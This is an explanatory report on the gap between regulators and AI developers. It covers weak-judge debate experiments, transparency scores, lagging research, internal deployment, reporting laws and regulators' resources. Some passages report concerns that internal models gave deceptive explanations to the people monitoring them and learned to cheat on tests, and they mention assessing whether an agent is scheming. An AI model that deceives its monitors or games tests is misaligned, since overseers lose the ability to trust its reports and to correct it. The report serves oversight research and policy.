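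Combining several people's judgements seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve individual accuracy. A regulator might benefit from collecting its reviewers' opinions separately before they meet.

In these experiments, judges' accuracy does not change in a simple way as the gap in ability grows. Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a fairly strong judge, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% with debate, though this could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is only somewhat weaker than the debaters. However, the human judges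 benefited from debate even though they were probably the furthest behind the debaters.

A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues tested the difference in ability more directly by having AI models play both sides of four oversight games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the results, saying that debate had the highest success rate of the four when the difference in skill was the same, but that success fell in all of them as the supervised system became stronger. Recchia and colleagues caution that in a related debate experiment by the same team, stronger judges may have done better only because they already knew more of the answers. Similarly, when they reanalysed an earlier study in which people with AI help beat both the AI and people working alone, they found that the assisted people had probably used their own knowledge where they had it and deferred to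 the model elsewhere. That advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

### From quiz questions to safety claims

None of these experiments tested officials reviewing a company's safety claims. Officials could be better judges than the participants because they can consult specialists, spend weeks on a decision and demand documents. They may also have more reason to be sceptical than someone paid a few dollars to answer trivia questions. The *SciPredict* result suggests that relevant expertise can help a great deal.

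More time alone may not be enough. Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers 20 minutes per question and internet access, and some could earn a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. The freelancers still became more confident in wrong answers. The researchers suggest that people assessing whether a powerful model is aligned (reliably pursues the goals its developers intended) could be biased in the same way, because they already know what the model or its developer will claim. Officials could plausibly have the same bias, though the experiment shows it only for factual questions.

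The effect of long explanations may carry over less well to specialists. Lay participants probably relied on length because they couldn't assess the content. But a small agency that receives a safety report of several hundred pages could easily have the same difficulty.

The largest difference is that a quiz question has a known answer, whereas a safety claim may depend on how much weight to give a particular experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of researchers who train a model to have a known fault and study how it behaves. Someone must then judge how relevant the results are to whether a different, more advanced AI agent is scheming. Human experts may disagree, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. Breaking a safety claim into smaller questions helps only if people can answer those questions more reliably.

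Regulators also make too few decisions for their ECE to be meaningful. Suppose a regulator approves ten systems in a year and is 95% confident that each is safe. If only 80% of such systems were really safe, there would be an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten were. If the regulator were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one was dangerous. A year with no failures, or with one, is therefore only weak evidence of how good the regulator's judgement is. Some faults may also go undetected.

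The test suggested earlier, in which officials judge systems with known faults, would provide more data. It could use safety reports with deliberate flaws. If 30 officials each judged 20 reports, they would produce 600 confidence ratings to compare with the known flaws, enough for a useful estimate of both ECE and AUC for the group. The reports would have to be shorter than real ones, and people might find planted flaws easier to spot than natural ones. But developers' staff could judge the same reports, and the difference between the two groups' scores would measure the knowledge gap on a task much closer to actual oversight.

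## What AI developers disclose to regulators and researchers

Officials can judge a safety report only if a developer gives them one. The law requires some disclosure, but developers voluntarily publish much of what officials and independent researchers can read. Counting disclosures is easier than testing understanding, and one group of researchers has counted them three times.

### How the Transparency Index scores a company

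*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the latest edition of an index that grades companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern how a company built its main model, such as where the training data came from and how much energy training used. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including whether the company tested it for risks. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

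The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report covering every indicator, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports for six others using public documents. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined and do not appear in the index. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. First-round scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would have agreed about 57% of the time. The researchers therefore disagreed about a quarter as often as chance would predict. They settled their disagreements by discussion and sent every company its results. Companies then corrected or added information on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

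| Group | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 15 |

The overall average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and without IBM the average would be about 36. Companies that let anyone download their models are not always open about how they made them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all offer their models for download, but they average only 30.

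Many more companies published evidence of what their models can do than of what might go wrong. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of their model's capabilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and only three published tests of how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the answers before.

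### Has disclosure declined?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the drop from the 2024 average score of 58 as a fall in transparency, while noting that the criteria had changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

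The list of companies also changed. Based on the published changes in their scores, the nine companies that appear in both editions fell by an average of 5 or 6 points, compared with the headline drop of 17. Most of the 17-point drop came from replacing some fairly open companies with four newcomers whose scores averaged about 22.

The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, while those whose reports the researchers wrote scored 25. Writing a report lets a company add facts it has never published, but companies that agree to write one are probably more open anyway.

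The most convincing evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing supplier, but neither did so in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. In contrast, IBM's and Writer's scores rose by 31 and 16 points.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October, still reported the 2025 scores. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) shows that the 2026 AI Index reports the same fall from 58 to 40, but it uses the same measurement and so does not independently confirm the decline.

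### Why a disclosure score does not measure understanding

The index measures public access, which is only the first step towards understanding. For example, IBM earns a point for reporting that its model scored 0.85 on a discrimination test where higher is better, but an official who doesn't know what questions are on the test can't tell whether 0.85 is good enough for a hiring tool.

A developer can earn a point without disclosing the information requested. If it doesn't know how much energy its training used because a cloud provider has the figures, it gets credit for saying so and naming the provider. It generally also gets credit for explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. This is fair to the developer, but a higher score doesn't always mean that officials know more.

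The total also gives every indicator the same weight, so a figure for water use counts as much as a test for dangerous capabilities. Companies with similar totals can disclose different things. DeepSeek and Meta finished one point apart but received different marks on 29 of the 100 indicators.

Public information can go unnoticed because it is hard to find. For the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues compared their search with an AI agent's. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. The researchers had designed the indicators and knew what to look for, so an official with less time would probably miss more.

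On the other hand, the index can understate what a regulator knows, because it leaves out anything a company has disclosed in confidence.

### What only companies can study

Independent researchers can fill some of the gaps by studying AI systems themselves. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared independent research with research from inside AI companies. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, using keyword searches of a public database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each paper had an author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted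 as half a paper for OpenAI.

Company researchers focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while university researchers did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Neither group published much about risks in everyday use. Searches for topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion matched about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

Those percentages may be too low. The searches covered only titles and abstracts, and the search for effects on users' behaviour used words such as "addictive" and "persuasion". A study of people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot might contain neither word. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports companies publish alongside new models, which can include risk tests. The difference between 4% and 6% is too small to show that companies avoid awkward subjects, and a larger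 share of company papers than university papers dealt with safety and reliability (16% compared with 12%).

Only the companies have the details of training and internal tests, full records of users' conversations, and internal reports of safety incidents. A university researcher can ask a chatbot a thousand medical questions and count the dangerous answers. But without the conversation records, nobody outside the company can say how often patients ask such questions or what they do next. Outsiders have to rely on incidents reported in the press and a few released collections of conversations.

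Companies publish some of this information themselves. Anthropic, for example, has released an analysis of a million conversations. But Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, its privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered only people using Anthropic's own app and not the businesses that build products on its models. IBM and Writer told the index's researchers that they lack information about how their business customers use their models.

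### Research on outdated models

By the time outside research is published, developers have often replaced the models it describes. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Among the roughly half for which the lag could be measured, the average time between the release of the newest model named and the date of publication rose from about 4 months to about 18.

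Some increase in the average lag was inevitable because discontinued models keep getting older. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023, the lag would have reached about 33 months. They moved to newer models, but not fast enough to stop the lag from growing.

Randomised trials, usually the most reliable kind of medical evidence, had a median lag of 21 months, compared with 3 months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. The difference seems to come more from the choice of model than from trials taking longer. About 62% of the trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials lagged no more than other research, though there were only 22 such trials. Half of all the trials did not specify which version they had tested. A health regulator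 that relied only on randomised trials would therefore draw much of its evidence from studies of some of the oldest systems.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in 40 hand-picked publications from a wider range of research. The newest model tested was typically 395 days old in journal articles and 56 days old in preprints. Only 7 of the 40 identified the model precisely enough for a reader to know which version produced the results.

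*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how much less capable the older models were, which a lag in months doesn't show. It uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one scale. In the median paper, the models were 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

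The 10.45-point figure is uncertain because most papers don't report when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. If they dated a test too late, its models would look further behind than they were. In the 746 papers that reported a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. However, researchers who report dates may be more careful to test recent models.

The abstracts may mislead officials who read nothing else. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of them drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. An official who reads that AI fails at medical diagnosis may not realise that the study tested a small, old model without internet access. The finding may still apply, though, because the newest model might fail the same test, and a hospital might still be using the old one.

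### Systems that stay inside the company

These comparisons use the best public models, so they leave out the further gap between those models and the ones developers use internally. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system within the company, whether or not the company ever releases that system. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more power. Developers may use "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request, and may let a system edit the company's code or start training new models. A regulator that tested only the public version would miss these differences.

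A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company before it demands information. This can be difficult for an unreleased model, which hasn't produced the user reports and other signals that follow a release. For example, if a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, the regulator can't show that a model is covered without knowing how much the developer used, and it may have no right to ask until it has shown that.

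The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let officials request code, training data and the model itself from any developer it covers, but they would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill would ban developers from deploying a system without complying, but the ban would apply only once the system left the developer's control. A company could break the law undetected for years unless it released the system or an employee reported it.

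Some of what the public knows about these systems comes from employees and journalists. In November 2026, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* cited more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was dangerously outgrowing human control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which describes the debate Mills reported, staff at the two companies disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. They worried that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to cheat. They also worried about the most advanced internal models, which reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

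Anonymous sources may not be typical of the thousands of people who work at these companies, and their accounts don't show how often the problems occur. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Holding a model back protects the public from some misuse but also deprives regulators of the information a release would provide. If the reports of deceptive explanations are accurate, the companies could also misinform a regulator unintentionally.

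Members of Congress responded publicly to the news story. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Legislators may have had other information, but a press leak is a poor basis for oversight because they can't decide when it comes or what it covers.

### What the law requires developers to report

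The European Union, California and New York have adopted reporting duties for developers of advanced models. The table shows the main duties as of January 2026, weeks after New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Later amendments may have changed the details.

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Duties began in August 2025, with penalties due from August 2026 | Signed in September 2025 | Signed in December 2025 |
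| Public information | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a report before each new frontier model's release | Nearly the same as California |
| Internal use | A general description of safety procedures, for the riskiest models | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter |
| Serious incidents | Developers must report them at any stage of a model's life | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

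The EU entries partly describe a code of practice that companies can sign as a way to comply with the law. Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had signed all of it by late 2025, and xAI had signed part. The others, including Meta, would have to find another way to show that they comply.

New York does the most to address the circular problem described above. Large developers must register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and renew the registration every two years. The state then knows which companies to watch, although the register does not list their internal systems. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects employees who assess serious risks and report their concerns. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report.

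Both states require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The quarterly reports are summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. Europe's rules probably cover many models that companies use internally, but the detailed reports on a model's capabilities and risks are due only when the developer puts it on the market.

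Companies can largely decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Suppose a company treats any improvement of less than 10% as minor, and its internal model improves by 2% a week. No single week's change would require a disclosure, but after a 13-week quarter the model would be about 29% better (1.02¹³ ≈ 1.29). The company might report this in its next quarterly summary, but by then officials would have relied on an outdated description for up to three months.

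Wan and colleagues expected the EU's required summaries of training data to raise scores in the 2026 index. Without a new edition, there is no comparable measurement of the summaries' effect.

### The case for keeping some information private

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Google told the index's researchers that the amount of computing power used in training, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors copy its methods and might help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Google also said that people could use details of its training data to plant harmful material in it. Companies may also fear that publishing their risk tests or data sources will invite lawsuits.

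IBM's score of 95 shows that nearly full disclosure is possible, but it may put other companies at a greater disadvantage. IBM estimated the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, a small fraction of what the leading companies spend to train theirs, so it has less to lose if someone copies its methods. It also sells mainly to businesses, which may choose a supplier partly for its openness. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30.

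Security is a weaker reason for withholding general information. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues argue that disclosing this level of detail does little or no harm to security. Broad claims of secrecy are also difficult to assess. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the indicators, that the information was proprietary, so a reader can't tell which disclosures would help a competitor and which would only embarrass the company.

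Confidential reporting meets many of these objections, because companies can give regulators information without revealing it to competitors. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access to data on how people use AI systems. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel companies to hand over the rest. Companies that shared data, and researchers who looked for faults in good faith, would have some protection from lawsuits. Similarly, banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the government in secret and can't be sued for doing so in good faith.

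Keeping disclosures confidential has drawbacks. A regulator that held details of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for spies. Fewer people could also spot mistakes. Hundreds of outside researchers can point out a missing test in a published safety report, but a confidential summary may reach only a few officials. Some outside groups, such as METR, have reviewed companies' claims with inside access, but they depend on the companies' permission. Officials who receive confidential reports therefore need more expertise of their own than officials who can draw on public criticism.

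## What regulators and legislatures have to work with

Officials who receive confidential reports need enough skilled colleagues, money and equipment to make sense of them. Counts of these resources are proxy indicators and can mislead, because a regulator needs both specialists and permission to examine a model, and may have only one of the two.

### Staff and pay

Counts of a regulator's staff can vary by source. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) cites an official reply to a member of the European Parliament that put the office's staff at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models. In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles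 povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* put it at 37. The lower figures may reflect departures or a stricter definition of staff.

Using the office's total headcount could therefore make the EU's team look about four times as large in a comparison with another government. Some of the office's six units promote research and innovation, and European Business Review complained early on that the headline number covered much more than the AI Act. A better figure for enforcement is probably the 71 people in the safety and the regulation and compliance units, reported in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

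The EU's AI Office also seems to have taken about two years to reach 140 staff, the size planned for its opening. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), the Commission expected to have that many when the office opened in June 2024, but it later gave a total of just over 125.

Announced jobs are even weaker evidence. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 enforcement posts for 2027. The posts start as one-year contracts, depend on a budget the EU had not yet agreed, and include paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 111. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people, which may be the same posts.

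Headcount is also hard to interpret without knowing the workload. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the office has sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With 71 people, it has just over two officials per company to read the answers. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* suggests that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. That figure is a judgement about need, but it relates staffing to the work required.

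Counting only specialists is an improvement if they have the right expertise. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office recruited 27 technology specialists in two early rounds. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That helps with hacking risks but is less useful for judging whether an experiment on deceptive models is sound.

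CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* counted years of experience instead, and reported that Britain's institute hired over 50 years' worth of technical expertise from leading AI companies in its first three months. Counting years adds information that a headcount misses, but ten people with five years each and fifty people with one year each get the same total. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly, since a researcher who left a company two years ago hasn't worked with its current systems. Neither method would have shown that the EU's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

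Pay indicates whom a regulator can hire. Dagens PS blames the EU's rigid salary scales for slow recruitment, while Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that the British institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits. Comparing salaries alone understates the difference between governments and companies, because companies can also offer stock. But some specialists will accept less money for public service, so a regulator that pays less doesn't always get weaker staff.

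### Budgets on both sides

The British government's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test advanced models. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the renamed US AI Safety Institute (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). There seems to be no current official headcount for either body, but official budgets are available from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025), a letter by members of Congress (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026) and NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The table compares these budgets with the companies' spending on lobbying in the United States, as reported by Transformer.

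| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025–26 |
| UK AI Security Institute, planned | £60 million a year | 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| CAISI, allocated by Congress | $10 million | 2026 |
| CAISI, planned by NIST | $28 million | 2027 |
| Lobbying by Meta | $26 million | 2025 |
| Lobbying by Google | $16.5 million | 2025 |
| Lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic together | $6 million | 2025 |

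Meta alone spent more than twice as much on lobbying as Congress gave CAISI. The gap in technical spending is larger. If training a leading model costs $300 million, which fits the "hundreds of millions" mentioned earlier, one training run costs 30 times CAISI's allocation. That ratio exaggerates CAISI's disadvantage, because testing a model is far cheaper than training one.

Sources disagree about CAISI's budget. NIST gives its starting point as $11 million instead of $10 million, and IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. These sources may be counting different funds. NIST's plan would also cut its total laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million, so CAISI could gain funding but lose help from colleagues elsewhere in NIST.

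Not all of CAISI's budget should count as spending on oversight. CAISI is not a regulator, and the focus areas that NIST (2026) lists for it include spreading American AI through the economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. Some of this work will still teach officials a great deal about AI models.

In Britain, DSIT intends the £60 million a year to maintain the institute's current operations. If inflation is 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. The cost of training the leading models has been rising far faster than inflation. The knowledge gap can therefore widen while the budget stays steady, especially if newer models take more work to test.

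### Computing power, testing and outside advice

A regulator's computing power is usually measured by the number of chips it has or the calculations they can perform per second. The budgets above don't separate spending on computing power from salaries. Computing power is also a poor guide to testing ability, because a regulator can often test a model on the developer's computers. This saves money but may let the developer see what the regulator is looking for. Computing power also can't always make up for missing access, as the simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues showed.

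Testing ability is harder to measure. A regulator could publish the number of models it has tested, but it may learn less from a hundred runs of a public benchmark than from one difficult experiment. Testing ability also depends on access. Before August 2026, the EU's safety unit had more than 40 people but could not make companies hand over information or open their models. The same staff can now demand both, but an index based on staff numbers would not have changed when they gained those powers.

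Independent advice can supplement a small staff. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser and has a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel's headcount can't be compared directly with the safety unit's, because the experts may work only a few days a year. If each gave five days, they would provide 300 days of work, about as much as one and a half full-time employees. Their value depends more on whether officials ask them the right questions and show them the evidence than on how many of them there are.

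### Thirteen regulators and a frozen budget

Britain has no single AI regulator, but at least 13 of its regulators have some responsibility for AI. On 4 February 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether these regulators had the resources, expertise and powers to protect people. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, called a lack of resources the greatest hurdle (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). Her commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounts to a 35% cut. Restoring its purchasing power would take a budget of about £26 million.

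That budget covers all of the commission's work on equality, so it doesn't show how much the commission spends on AI. The AI team could have grown under a frozen budget by taking money from other work. Stephenson also had an obvious interest in asking for more money. Even so, it is hard to see how the commission could add expertise in a new technology without cutting something else.

The witnesses told the committee that existing law could largely deal with discrimination by AI, but that regulators were short of capacity. As a result, much of their enforcement is reactive. The equality commission, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom, also have no power to approve or refuse an AI product before its launch. A larger budget would let them investigate more complaints but would not give them that power.

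The number of regulators is a poor measure of how much they know about AI. Thirteen regulators with three AI specialists each would have 39 in total, but perhaps none would have a team large enough to test an advanced model. A single regulator with all 39 could build that team but might know less about hospitals or broadcasting. The witnesses preferred better coordination to one large AI regulator, and four regulators already share knowledge through a forum set up in 2020.

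### Expertise in the US Congress

In 1972, Congress created its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved its studies. According to Transformer, the office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Policy analyst Zach Graves thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million.

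The four companies in the table spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than the old office would cost today. The comparison is crude because Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI, and a lobbyist may tell a legislator something true and useful. The spending figures also don't measure what legislators believed. They do show how much companies can spend on presenting their side, which matters when a legislator has nobody independent to check their claims.

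A science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, has taken over part of the old office's role. The team began in 2019 with 49 people and now has more than 100. They cover all of science and technology, so the headcount doesn't show how many understand AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

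Fellowships place more specialists near legislators. TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices, the Horizon Fellowship places experts in Congress and federal agencies, and the Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career conservative staff. Critics say such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships are broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself. A count of fellows would be more informative if it also recorded who pays them and how many stay in government.

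Germany never closed its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched. How quickly a legislature gets independent advice on a new technology may be a better indicator than how many advisers it has, because it measures the advisers' output.

### A proposal for governments to measure AI themselves

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments relied too much on gathering experts after a problem appeared. It proposed that they build permanent teams to measure AI repeatedly over time. Some teams would test systems already in use, for example for bias. Others would follow research papers, benchmark results and computing costs to see which abilities might soon reach the market.

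Whittlestone and Clark's main example was a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed differently for different groups of people. They wanted continuous testing of this kind, since companies keep updating their systems. They thought governments could pay outsiders for some of the work but should set the goals and keep the central data themselves. Doing so would train officials who could also advise other departments.

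They warned that a government might create a measurement team whose results never reached decision-makers. To avoid this, they suggested starting with small projects that a particular department needed, such as recording cases of harm, tracking which industries use AI, or finding out who controls computing power, data and talent.

Under Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, governments would normally examine what any customer could buy and would not seek companies' internal information, apart from some confidential sharing about security threats. They would therefore have been unable to see systems that developers use only internally. The EU has gone further on access. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order changes and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

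Governments have made less progress on routine monitoring, as the Cambridge survey of financial regulators showed. *The Closing Window* (2026) still calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, five years after the original proposal. It also warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so a government could receive every report on time and still be unaware of them.

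Whittlestone and Clark predicted that, without such a programme, the information gap between governments and companies would widen and companies would fund their own measurement schemes. Governments have partly adopted the idea through institutes in Britain, the United States and Europe, so the years since 2021 do not fully test the prediction. Nobody measured the gap in 2021, so it is impossible to say how much it has grown.

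### How counts become an index

A composite index combines many indicators into one score. In the usual method, a country's score is

*S* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

where each *g* is its score on one component and each *w* is the weight of that component. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) describes this method in the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries on seven components, and examines how subjective weights affect the ranking.

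*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) grades 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions and then four pillars: the development of AI, the conditions for governing it, the instruments of governance (such as strategies and laws) and the effectiveness of governance. The indicator for governance bodies measures only whether a country has set up or designated one, so an agency with two employees counts as much as one with 200. The measure of computing power includes the country's listed supercomputers, which its regulators may never use.

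On one indicator, a country loses points for having more reported AI incidents, both in total and relative to the size of its economy. A government that started recording incidents properly might therefore score worse than one that ignored them.

The next step is to put different units, such as laws and supercomputers, on a common scale. For their simplest scaling, Zeng and colleagues use

score = 25 × (*x* − *μ*) / *σ* + 50

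where *x* is the country's figure, *μ* is the average across countries and *σ* measures how spread out they are. They cut off scores below 0 or above 100. If this formula were applied to regulators' staff, with an average of 40 and a spread of 20, a regulator with 60 people would score 75. If every regulator then doubled its staff, all the scores would stay the same. They would also stay the same if developers hired ten times as many people. A relative score can rank regulators against one another but can't show whether any of them is catching up with the companies.

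Averaging in stages can produce unequal weights. The AGILE Index averages the dimensions within each pillar and then averages the four pillars. The pillar for governance instruments has seven dimensions, so having a governance body counts for 1/4 × 1/7, or about 3.6% of the total. The pillar for governing conditions has two, so the incident count counts for 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%. Reported incidents have 3.5 times the nominal weight of having a governance body.

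An invented example shows how much weights matter. Two regulators have scores out of 100 for staff, computing power and access to companies' models.

| | Northern regulator | Southern regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 90 | 40 |
| Computing power | 60 | 50 |
| Access | 30 | 75 |
| Total with equal weights | 60 | 55 |
| Total with half the weight on access | 52.5 | 60 |

The northern regulator leads when the three components have equal weights, but the southern regulator leads if access gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. The order changes when the weight on access passes 40%. No statistical rule can determine whether that weight should be 35% or 45%, because the answer depends on whether a given regulator is held back more by what it can't see or by what it can't interpret.

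Averaging also lets a strength in one area make up for a complete failure in another. A regulator with 100 for staff, 100 for computing power and 0 for access would score 67 with equal weights, although it couldn't examine any model. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root would give it 0, which reflects its abilities more accurately.

If a country lacks a figure for one year, Zeng and colleagues estimate it from the previous year's figure and the average growth elsewhere. If there is no earlier figure, they use the country's scores on related items. This approach is reasonable for internet use but poor for oversight, where a missing figure may mean that the government never collected it.

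*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves empty fields out of its economic averages, so a missing score can leave a country with a higher average than a low score would. A country with four scores of 8 averages 8 if the fifth is missing, but 6.5 if the fifth is 0.5. The index also gives 8 points out of 10 for an established AI regulator and 5 for one that the government has only announced.

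Small changes can also attract a lot of attention. China overtook the United States to take first place in the 2025 AGILE Index. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American drop in rank mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of a presidential order on AI safety. Cutting a country's score for general AI laws from 100 to 50 would lower its overall score by only about 0.6 points, before rescaling. The scoring rules still list the United States as an example of a country with full marks for such laws, so it is unclear how many points it lost. Research institutes in Beijing produced the index with Chinese government funding, which is a reason to check the scoring but doesn't prove bias. The change in ranking is not evidence that Chinese officials had come to understand AI better than American officials.

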